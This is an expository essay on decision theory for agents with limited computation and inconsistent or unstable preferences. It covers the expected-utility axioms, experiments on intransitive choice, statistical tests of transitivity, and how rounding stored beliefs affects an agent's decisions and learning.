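# Decision theory for agents with limited computation and inconsistent or unstable preferences

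## What standard decision theory asks of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit, or ought to fit, with what the agent believes and wants. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one, usually a person but sometimes an organisation, an animal or a machine. The standard theory assumes an agent with one settled ranking of outcomes, exact probabilities and no limit on calculation. Actual agents run out of time, answer differently when someone rewords the question, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Since the 1950s, researchers have done a good deal of work to specify sensible choices for agents like that. They take most of their vocabulary from the standard theory, though they often disagree with it.

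### A small decision with numbers

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) describes someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus to an appointment. Walking gets her there a little late whatever the traffic. The bus gets her there early if traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. Bradley gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

| | Heavy traffic (credence 0.3) | Light traffic (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
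|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | very late: 0 | early: 10 | 7 |
| Walk | a little late: 6 | a little late: 6 | 6 |

A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that represents how much she wants an outcome, and a preference is a comparison between options. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by her credence that it will result. With a credence of 0.3 in heavy traffic, the bus has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and walking has 6. The standard theory requires her to prefer the option with the higher expected utility, so she takes the bus. If her credence in heavy traffic rose above 0.4, the expected utility of the bus would fall below 6 and she would walk.

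The utility of 6 for arriving a little late needs justification, because the decision depends on it. A ranking of the three outcomes alone would also allow 9, and with 9 she should walk. Her attitude to risk fixes the number at 6, since she is indifferent between arriving a little late for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of arriving early and a 40 per cent chance of arriving very late. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling every utility and adding five would change no decision.

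### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern justified averaging utilities by deriving utilities from preferences. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield known outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions on those preferences.

1. Completeness: for any options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. If both hold, it is indifferent.
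2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: give A and B the same chance (short of certainty) of turning into some third option C, and the preference between them stays as it was.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

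The derivation starts by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between any outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in the ranking. The lottery then contains only the best and worst outcomes. If the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery it amounts to, the total chance of the best outcome is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility. This sum is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries with a higher one.

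Each of the axioms can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses whether an agent must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. For economists who define preference as whatever the agent chooses, completeness holds automatically, because a forced choice always produces a preference. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and an agent may not have made that judgement.

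People will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. Continuity still seems wrong to those of them who say they would accept no chance of death for $10.

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and 1 of nothing. Many of the same people choose 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 over 34 chances of $2,400. The second problem differs from the first only in replacing 66 chances of $2,400 with 66 chances of nothing in both options, so switching from the safer option to the riskier one violates independence. A single ranking of the four options can reproduce these choices, but no utility function produces that ranking when the options are ranked by their average utility.

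Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the bus passenger isn't given the odds of heavy traffic. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both credences and utilities from preferences over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If an agent would rather win a prize if traffic is heavy than win the same prize if it is light, it evidently thinks heavy traffic is more likely. With enough such comparisons, the preferences of an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms determine a unique set of credences. But the agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as a quiet ride on empty roads in heavy traffic, and the states must not depend on the act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed both requirements in 1965 by treating acts, states and outcomes as propositions, and by weighting each way an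 act could turn out by its probability given that act. A smoker's credence in a long life can then depend on whether she quits. But Jeffrey's axioms determine credences less precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more likely, so an agent's preferences may not reveal which one it believes is more likely.

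### Simon's objection

The subject began in 1955, when Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, criticized the standard model of the rational agent in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon wrote that economists postulate a man with wide knowledge of his circumstances, a stable system of preferences and the skill to compute which course of action ranks highest. Such an agent must foresee every possible outcome, attach a definite value to each, rank all the values completely, and know either what each act will lead to or the exact probabilities of its outcomes. Simon found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations.

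Simon proposed treating the agent's own limits as fixed conditions of the decision problem. The amount an animal can compute restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does, so a theory of rational choice has no reason to include only one of these limits. In his best-known rule, satisficing, the agent looks for an option that is good enough. He admitted that the evidence for his alternatives to the standard theory was casual observation, and he offered them as a start.

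One can reply that the standard theory describes an ideal, much as elementary mechanics leaves out friction, and that actual agents should come as close to it as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* presents this defence but notes that physicists add friction back in, whereas philosophers often treat results about ideal agents as final. Trying to come closer to the ideal can also be a mistake, as an example from Savage himself shows. To comply fully with the theory when betting on a remote digit of pi, a person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

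Bradley reserves the standard theory for agents who are consistent, believe every consequence of what they believe, and hold an opinion on everything relevant. He then asks what rationality requires of all other agents. This division seems right because it lets the axioms describe one kind of agent without requiring every agent to satisfy them.

### Limited computation, inconsistency and instability

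People often run together three ways of falling short of the standard theory, though each calls for a different remedy.

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the agent already accepts, so by the rules of probability it should be confident of it. It is not. Keeping one's beliefs free of contradiction is harder still. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that 140 logically independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10^42 cases to check, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts at 20 billion years' work for a very fast supercomputer. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2^140, the number of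 ways of marking each belief true or false.)

Preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options can reproduce them. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), describe a person who consults three experts and follows the majority. The experts rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the person's preferences form a cycle. An agent with cyclic preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off.

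Unstable preferences change with time, wording or setting while the options stay the same. Bell and his co-authors report that McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people having treatment A, 90 survive the treatment and 38 are alive after five years; for treatment B the figures are 100 and 26. When the researchers gave the figures as survival rates, 37 per cent chose B. When they gave the same figures as death rates, 61 per cent did. A frame is a feature of presentation, such as this wording, that leaves the options unchanged. Each person saw only one frame, so the percentages do not show any individual changing their choice. Still, if the two groups were alike, at least 24 people in 100 would have answered differently under the other wording. Other subjects saw both versions,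 and most of those who learned that they had contradicted themselves were inclined to change an answer but could not tell which one.

Unstable preferences can look inconsistent. Someone who picks A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday may have had a consistent ranking on each day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* warns that experiments on transitivity commonly confuse instability with inconsistency, and that preferences which conflict across time are not evidence of a conflict at any one time.

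An agent's preferences are incomplete when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, many people cannot say whether they would rather lose their hearing or the ability to walk. If they were exactly indifferent, adding £10 to one option would make them prefer it, but for most people it would not. Incomplete preferences need not be inconsistent. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the agent could complete its preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

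Limited computation can make preferences both inconsistent and unstable, in much the same way. Weighing every attribute of every outcome takes effort, so an agent with little computation to spare attends to whatever stands out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains framing effects this way: the agent thinks of the people saved when told how many will survive and of the people lost when told how many will die, without weighing both. What stands out can also depend on which options are being compared. An agent might notice speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and looks when comparing C and A. If B is faster than A, C is safer than B, and A is better looking than C, the agent will prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle.

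Larry Temkin has argued from cases like the cars that such preferences need not be transitive. John Broome, another philosopher, replies that the worth of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes the option, the description should include that change. Broome's reply is persuasive about which car is better, but it does little to help an agent that cannot consider three attributes at once.

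Limited computation does not always cause inconsistent preferences, and inconsistent preferences can have other causes. An agent with very little computing power can be perfectly consistent if it always buys the cheapest car. More computing power would help with the prime factors and perhaps with the treatments, but the person with three experts would face the same cycle even with unlimited time, because majority voting causes it.

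### Advising, describing and designing

A theory of choice can advise an agent, describe it, or guide whoever designs it. Bell and colleagues divide advice into setting a standard for an ideal agent (normative) and helping an actual person decide better (prescriptive). They judge a description by how well it matches observed choices, a standard by whether it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and practical help by whether people decide better with it. An objection to a theory in one of these roles may therefore not apply to it in another. A model that reproduces the effect of wording on the cancer patients could be an excellent description even though it would be terrible advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality gives an example from arithmetic, where the axioms of number theory are the standard for correct addition but nobody would teach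 them to a child to improve her sums.

Even the role of transitivity depends on what the theory is used for. Bell and his co-authors imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot choose between A and C. His adviser invents an option B, finds that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C, and concludes that he prefers A to C. This may help Johnson, but the adviser may also have talked him into a preference he never had. They therefore suggest also looking for an option D such that Johnson prefers C to D and D to A. If the adviser finds one, he has learned that Johnson's preferences are cyclic, but not whether Johnson prefers A or C.

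Expected utility is more useful to a designer as a standard for judging an agent's choices than as a procedure for making them. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* insists, the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose, but not how to arrive at them. Habits and simple rules may lead to the same acts with much less effort. Building an agent to apply the principle directly is impractical, because a robot with credences and utilities for every combination of just 50 logically independent propositions would have to store over two quadrillion numbers, unless the designer assumed some structure among them. Simon had already suggested in 1955 that a survey of definitions of rationality might guide the design of computing equipment.

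Anyone specifying choices for a limited agent has to start by diagnosing what goes wrong, since a preference cycle, a framing effect and an arithmetic error need different repairs. The next step is to decide how finely the agent should store its credences and utilities. This comes before setting a limit on computation because it affects how much computation every later calculation needs. The agent then needs a rule for choosing when no option is best under all its frames or rankings, and some protection against series of choices that look acceptable individually but add up to a loss. The last steps are to fit the resulting model to an agent's recorded choices and to check whether the agent really acts on the beliefs and desires in the model. Both have to wait until the specification is definite enough to yield predictions.

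## Finding out how an agent's choices are inconsistent

Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, once each. Its preferences may be cyclic, it may have a steady ranking and have made one mistake, or it may have changed its ranking partway through. Three choices aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. An investigator has to offer the agent each pair many times, estimate how often it picks each option, and work out what kinds of agent could have produced those rates.

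### Collecting the choices

The investigator offers the agent every pair of options repeatedly, varying which option comes first and how the choice is worded. Unrelated choices go in between so that the agent is less likely to repeat a remembered answer.

Choices should be tallied separately for each wording of the question, because pooling them can create a cycle that appears under neither wording. Suppose that under one wording the agent picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent and C over A 30 per cent. Its majority choices then give the ranking ABC. Under another wording the figures are 30, 70 and 80 per cent, which give the ranking BCA. The averages are 60, 65 and 55 per cent, so in the pooled data a majority of choices favours A over B, B over C, and C over A.

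Pooling people's choices has the same effect. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 31 people each chose once from each of 136 pairs of snacks. Their combined choices among Fruit Snacks, M&M's and Reese's are intransitive, but this can happen even if each person has a consistent ranking, as it did with the three experts.

The investigator should also let the agent answer that it has no preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that most experiments force a choice, so an agent that is indifferent, or that cannot compare the options, may pick each about half the time. Rates near one half easily produce a majority cycle by accident. More repetitions help distinguish a preference from chance. An agent with no preference between C and A will pick C at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time, but at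 least 60 times in 100 only about 3 per cent of the time.

### Testing the rates

Weak stochastic transitivity is the most common test of choice rates. If the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time. In the same case, strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate of picking A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odours, also uses a moderate version, which replaces the larger rate with the smaller.

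Suppose an agent picks A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and C over A with probability 0.6. It fails all these tests because it picks A over C with probability only 0.4. Its preferences could be cyclic, but it would make the same choices if it had a consistent ranking on each occasion and the ranking varied between occasions, with probability 0.4 for ABC, 0.3 for BCA and 0.3 for CAB.

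- ABC and CAB put A above B, so it picks A over B with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
- ABC and BCA put B above C, so it picks B over C with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
- BCA and CAB put C above A, so it picks C over A with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

These are exactly the observed rates, and the agent never had a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a dissertation adviser who behaves similarly, always picking the nearer of two meeting places her student offers. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays, and over the term her choices form a majority cycle. The student doubts her rationality until she explains how she chooses.

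A mixture of orderings cannot produce every set of rates, however. Consider the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". All three together would make a cycle, and denying all three would make the reverse cycle, so any ranking agrees with either one or two of them. Averaging over rankings gives the triangle condition:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The rates in the example add up to exactly 2, the highest sum allowed. If the agent picked C over A with probability 0.7, the sum would be 2.1 and no mixture of orderings could produce those rates. With up to five options, any forced-choice rates that satisfy the condition for every three options match some mixture of orderings. With six or more, the rates must satisfy further conditions.

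| Rates for A over B, B over C, C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Sum | Can a mixture of orderings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | holds | holds | 1.6 | yes |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | fails | fails | 2.0 | yes |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | fails | fails | 2.1 | no |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | holds | fails | 2.1 | no |

The last row, also from Regenwetter and colleagues, describes another student's adviser. He picks A over C only seven times in ten, but anyone who ranks A above B nine times in ten, and B above C nine times in ten, must rank A above C at least eight times in ten. He looks like the more reasonable of the two advisers because his majority choices follow the ranking ABC.

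With 20 independent choices per pair and rates near 0.7, the sum has a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large to distinguish a sum of 2.1 from a sum of 2. An observed sum of 2.1 is significantly above 2 at the usual 5 per cent level only with about 170 or more choices per pair.

Investigators also tend to conclude too much from a passed test. A test may fail to detect a violation of weak stochastic transitivity because it had too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that transitivity fails until the data show otherwise. By Toyoda's formula, establishing weak stochastic transitivity at the 5 per cent level takes about 26 choices per pair if the agent picks A over B, B over C and A over C 70 per cent of the time each, and about 105 if it picks them 60 per cent of the time.

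### What the rates leave out

Agents with different patterns of choice can have identical rates. Suppose the agent answers in rounds, with each of the three pairs appearing once per round. In 60 per cent of rounds it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 30 per cent it gives the reverse cycle, and in 10 per cent it follows the order ABC. Its rates are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the same as before, but nine rounds in ten are cyclic. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, constructs a similar case in which every round is cyclic and the triangle condition still holds. Birnbaum concludes that investigators should keep the answers from each round together and count whole patterns. This seems right, and it requires only better record-keeping.

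Interpreting the patterns also requires knowing how often the agent changes its ranking. An agent that keeps one ranking throughout a round produces a cyclic round only if it makes a mistake. If it instead draws a new ranking for every choice from the mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB, it produces the cycle in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 29 per cent of rounds and the reverse cycle in another 4 per cent. About a third of its rounds are then cyclic, even though each choice follows a consistent ranking.

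To measure how often an agent makes mistakes, Birnbaum offers it each pair twice in the same round. If the agent's true preference stays fixed during the round and it errs with probability e on each choice, its two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). So if they disagree in 18 per cent of rounds, the error rate is 10 per cent. The investigator can then calculate how many cyclic rounds these errors alone would produce and check whether the agent has more.

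### Five rival descriptions

**Noisy single utility.** Each option has a fixed utility. When choosing between two options, the agent adds an independent random error to each utility, always drawn from the same distribution, and picks the option with the higher total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed errors in 1927. In R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model, each option has a positive weight v, and the agent picks A over B with probability v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

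These models imply strong stochastic transitivity. The gap in utility between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and errors are less likely to reverse a wider gap. An agent that picks A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time each should pick A over C about 84 per cent of the time under Luce's model and about 85 per cent under Thurstone's. The agent in the example picks A over C 40 per cent of the time. Any reliable failure of strong stochastic transitivity refutes the noisy single-utility model.

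Many authors call this model "random utility", which causes confusion because the phrase also has a wider sense, in which an agent's utilities may vary from choice to choice in any way, including together. Apart from ties, random utility in the wider sense is the same as a mixture of orderings, and it implies neither strong nor weak stochastic transitivity. So the rates 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 fit it perfectly, even though they rule out random utility in the narrow sense. Models in which utilities vary according to a joint normal distribution fall between the two, and Regenwetter and colleagues note that these imply weak stochastic transitivity.

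**Mixture of orderings.** A reliable failure of the triangle condition refutes the mixture model. So do more cyclic rounds than the agent's errors and its switching between rankings could explain. Allowing for errors is important because some people choose an even chance of $84 or $10 over an even chance of $95 or $12, though no sensible ranking would place the first gamble higher. Birnbaum objects that a mixture model without errors fails once enough people do this, even if they only misread the screen.

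**Several rankings applied in sequence.** Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, suggested that people compare gambles on one attribute at a time. For example, five gambles might offer 7 chances in 24 of winning $28.00, 8 of $26.60, 9 of $25.20, 10 of $23.80 and 11 of $22.40. Someone who ignores a difference of one chance in 24 will choose the larger prize between any two neighbours in this list. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles is too large for her to ignore, so she chooses the last, and her choices form a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, generalise this into a theory of choice from any number of options. The agent applies numerical criteria in a fixed order, and each criterion counts only when the difference exceeds a threshold.

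Choices from larger sets can refute a theory like this even when choices from pairs cannot. In a simpler version from 2007, Manzini and Mariotti let the agent eliminate options by one criterion and then choose among the survivors by another. The agent might discard B whenever A is present and otherwise rank B first, C second and A third. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, it discards B and picks C. If an agent of this kind picks A from the pair A and B, and also from a large set containing both, it never picks B from a subset of the large set that contains A, so seeing it do so would refute the two-stage theory.

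Birnbaum (2010) devised tests of whether people consider the attributes of gambles separately. The tests don't require finding cycles in people's preferences. If people do consider attributes separately, two differences that are each too small to decide a choice should not decide it together, and changing an attribute by the same amount in both gambles should not reverse a preference. In four studies, most people violated both predictions.

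**Choice with frames.** Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008) let a choice depend on both the options and the frame. In the simplest case each frame has its own ranking, so a patient might rank treatments one way when the results are given as survival rates and another way when they are given as death rates. Choices that reliably cycle while the frame stays fixed would refute that version.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) also let choices depend on frames, but they count A as better than B only if the agent never picks B when A is available, under any frame. This relation cannot contain a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the agent could never pick anything from the three together, yet it has to pick something. No choices can refute a relation defined this way, but it may rank very few pairs of options. The agent in the running example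 sometimes picks each option over each of the others, so the relation ranks none of them unless some difference in frame explains the variation and the investigator sets some frames aside.

**Reason-based choice.** In the theory of the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, an agent has one fixed ranking of bundles of properties, but the context can change which properties of the options it cares about. That would account for the car buyer whose attention shifts between speed, safety and looks. *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (Kim 2012) defends the related view that people construct their preferences for each decision in light of the goal they have adopted, while their background attitudes stay stable.

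The theory makes predictions once the investigator can find out independently which properties matter to the agent. Suppose that a new context makes the agent care about fuel economy in addition to what it already cared about. The agent's preference between two cars should not change if neither is economical. It should also be indifferent between two cars that share every property it cares about. Without independent evidence about the properties, though, an investigator can always explain away a failed prediction by supposing that the agent cares about one more property.

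### One ranking per context

Giving each context its own ranking makes almost any choices look consistent. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each pair counts as a separate context, three rankings fit this cycle perfectly. Separate rankings can fit any set of choices in this way, so a good fit is no evidence for the description.

Data can refute such a description only if the agent makes several choices within one context. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of answers, and six of those fit a ranking. An agent that tosses a coin for every answer therefore has a 75 per cent chance of looking consistent in one context and about a 6 per cent chance of looking consistent in each of ten contexts. Five options give a much stricter test because they form ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns fit a ranking. A single context would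 then show about 88 per cent of coin-tossing agents to be inconsistent.

A better safeguard is to fit the model on some contexts and use it to predict choices in others. A model that links rankings to features of the context, such as whether the wording mentions deaths, makes testable predictions about new contexts, while a model that fits a separate, unconstrained ranking to each context makes none. The investigator should hold out whole contexts, because if she removes only scattered choices, the unconstrained rankings can often predict them from other choices in the same context.

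When there are too few contexts to hold any out, the investigator can penalise complexity instead. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, an extra free number in a model is justified only if it raises the logarithm of the data's probability by at least half the logarithm of the number of observations. With 100 choices per pair and rates of exactly 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, Luce's model has two free numbers, because only the ratios of the weights matter. A model with a separate rate for each pair has three. The third number must raise the log probability by about 2.9 and raises it by about 17, so the criterion clearly favours separate rates. Giving a second wording its own three rates would have to raise the log probability by about 8.6, which it would not do if the two wordings produced nearly the same choices.

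Loose assumptions about people, like loose assumptions about contexts, make it hard to tell whether preferences are unstable. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares direct choices between a safe and a risky option with choices inferred from the value people put on each. Researchers have often taken disagreement between the two methods as a sign of unstable preferences, but stable preferences can produce most combinations of results if people may differ from each other and make errors in almost any way. The paper builds a model with stricter assumptions, derives statistical tests of stability from it, and assembles 323 earlier experiments to compare with it.

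### Cycles in human choices

Tversky's experiment remains the best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences. He was trying to produce intransitive choices, and the gambles described above are modern equivalents of his. He selected eight students from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to choosing intransitively. Each student saw each of the ten pairs of the five gambles 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky concluded that individuals could choose intransitively.

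Later analyses weakened the statistical evidence. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the correct test. Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle condition. Six of the eight students had rates outside the range it permits, but the departure was significant for only one (p = 0.01) and borderline for another. One significant result among eight people picked because they seemed inconsistent is weak evidence.

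For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 undergraduates without screening them. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's, with payoffs adjusted to 2007 prices; cash gambles with equal expected payoffs; and gambles with non-cash prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each participant chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair in each set, made 818 choices in all including practice and fillers, and played one of the chosen gambles for real. On Tversky's gambles, four people's choice rates violated the triangle condition, one of them significantly. On the equal-payoff gambles, eight people's rates violated it, and the only significant violation came from the same person. None of the violations on the gambles with non-cash prizes was significant.

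The researchers also checked whether the test could have detected intransitive choices. They randomly picked 1,000 sets of rates that no mixture of orderings can produce, simulated 20 choices per pair, and correctly rejected the mixture in 76.6 per cent of cases. This figure overstates how well the test detects slight cycles, because randomly picked rates are often far from anything a mixture could produce. With 20 choices per pair, a slight cycle with a sum of 2.1 would usually go undetected.

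Counting cycles doesn't help. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 options consistently except for one reversed pair. If the reversed options are two places apart, there is one cycle, and if they are at opposite ends, there are 100. In their experiment, the two sets of choices with a significant violation contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but 12 sets without one contained more than 29. A commentary by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) makes a similar criticism of *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain study that sorted participants by an index of intransitivity not based on any model of choice.

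Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles is thin but disputes Regenwetter and colleagues' reasoning. Their test assumes that successive choices are independent and that choice rates stay constant. Birnbaum compared their participants' answers across the 20 repetitions and found that 15 of the 18 answered less similarly in repetitions that were further apart. Preferences seem to have drifted during the session. In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for a while and later followed its exact reverse.

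In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered 327 people each choice twice. For all ten pairs, a person's first answer helped to predict the second, and by a wide margin, which would not happen if successive choices were independent. A model with true preferences and independent errors fitted every pair. For three of the gambles, they estimated that about 1 per cent of people had truly cyclic preferences. Of the 183 people who contradicted themselves at most once, 77 per cent had the same consistent ranking and 9 per cent had its reverse. At least for these gambles, an investigator should start by assuming one ranking with errors and add cycles only if that model does not fit the data.

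A few people may still have real cycles. One of the 18 undergraduates chose the second gamble over the first 80 per cent of the time, the third over the second 85 per cent and the fourth over the third 90 per cent, but the fourth over the first only 20 per cent. This person made the complete cycle of choices in 12 of 20 repetitions. Under the assumptions of Regenwetter and colleagues, no mixture of orderings would produce the cycle in more than about 32 per cent of repetitions, so 12 or more would be very unlikely (p = 0.008). But Birnbaum found the pattern by looking through several sets of four gambles, which makes a chance result more likely than that figure suggests. He suspects that any real cycles arise because people can't tell similar pie charts of the odds apart, and so treat slightly different probabilities as equal.

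Response times also provide evidence for cycles. People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better, so response times add information about preferences that choices alone don't provide. Economists who used them to reanalyse two earlier experiments found that random error around a consistent ranking could not explain a substantial share of the intransitive patterns. Among animals, Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations of the triangle condition in four of 12 gray jays from an earlier study.

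Choices can also be unstable without forming cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with injuries to a part of the brain involved in valuing options. They chose 15 times between each pair of five items in several categories. Their choices between the same items varied, but a mixture of consistent rankings could account for them.

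## Storing beliefs at limited resolution

No memory can hold a credence to unlimited precision, so anyone specifying an agent must decide how precisely it stores its beliefs. A coarse credence can take only a few distinct levels. The exact credences that the agent stores as the same level form a cell, and that level is the cell's representative. The designer chooses the number of cells, their boundaries and the value that represents each one.

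### Boundaries where the best action changes

Suppose a bet costs 6 and pays 10 if it rains. An agent with credence p in rain expects a profit of 10p − 6, so the bet is worth taking when p is above 0.6. An agent might round its credence to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the evidence supports 0.62, the agent stores 0.5, declines the bet and forgoes an expected profit of 0.2.

This agent errs only when the exact credence lies between 0.6 and 0.625, the boundary between the cells for 0.5 and 0.75. Moving that boundary to 0.6 removes the error. This bet needs only two cells, divided at 0.6, so a single bit of memory works as well as an exact credence. An agent that also faces a bet costing 3 needs another boundary at 0.3. Boundaries improve the agent's choices only at credences where the best action changes.

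Adding levels can increase an agent's average loss if the levels are in the wrong places. If every exact credence is equally likely, the five-level agent loses about 0.003 per bet on average. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, the boundary nearest 0.6 is at about 0.643, further away than with five levels, and the average loss triples to about 0.009.

Often the designer doesn't know which bets the agent will face. If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, an agent that stores p as q loses an average of 5(p − q)², because it errs only when the break-even credence falls between p and q. If every exact credence is also equally likely, the best K cells are equally wide, each represented by its midpoint. The average loss is then 5/(12K²), so each extra bit of memory, which doubles K, cuts the loss to a quarter.

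A credence in rain is a point on a line, so its cells are intervals. With three possibilities, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the agent's credences form a point in a triangle, and cells could have many shapes. In *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2025) study ways of merging a continuous spread of points into finitely many. They prove that if one such merger is uniquely best for an objective that never changes too steeply, it merges points only within the cells of a power diagram. Each cell in a power diagram has a site and a weight, and a point belongs to the cell with the smallest value of squared distance to the site minus the weight. The boundaries between cells are straight, and a designer can search over sites and weights instead of arbitrary shapes.

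### Evidence that arrives in pieces

Rounding also affects how an agent learns. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, or odds of 1, and receives ten independent signals, each 1.2 times as probable if it is going to rain as if it is not. Each signal should multiply the odds of rain by this likelihood ratio of 1.2, so all ten should bring the odds to 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 and the credence to about 0.86.

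An agent that stores beliefs at only five levels and rounds after each signal stays at 0.5. Each signal raises its belief to 0.545, which it rounds back to 0.5 before the next one arrives, so even a thousand such signals would have no effect.

| How the ten signals arrive | What the five-level agent stores |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.5 throughout |
| In two batches of five | 0.75, then 1 |
| All together | 0.75 |

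If the agent processes the signals in two batches of five, the first batch raises its credence in rain to 0.71, which it stores as 0.75. The second raises it from 0.75 to 0.88, which the agent stores as 1. The agent is then certain of rain, and no later signal can lower its credence unless that signal would be impossible in rain.

The order of signals can also change the agent's final belief. Suppose one signal favours rain with a likelihood ratio of 2 and another counts against rain with a ratio of 1.7. The agent ends at 0.75 if the signal for rain comes first and at 0.5 if it comes second. An exact Bayesian, which updates by the rules of probability without rounding, ends at 0.54 in either order.

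A designer can fix some of these problems with simple changes. Replacing 0 and 1 with levels slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 keeps the agent from becoming irreversibly certain. Rounding randomly lets weak signals accumulate. For example, 0.545 lies 18 per cent of the way from 0.5 to 0.75, so the agent can store 0.75 with probability 0.18 and 0.5 otherwise. Its stored credence after the first signal is then correct on average, though it may be far off in any single run.

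### Learning with a fixed number of memory states

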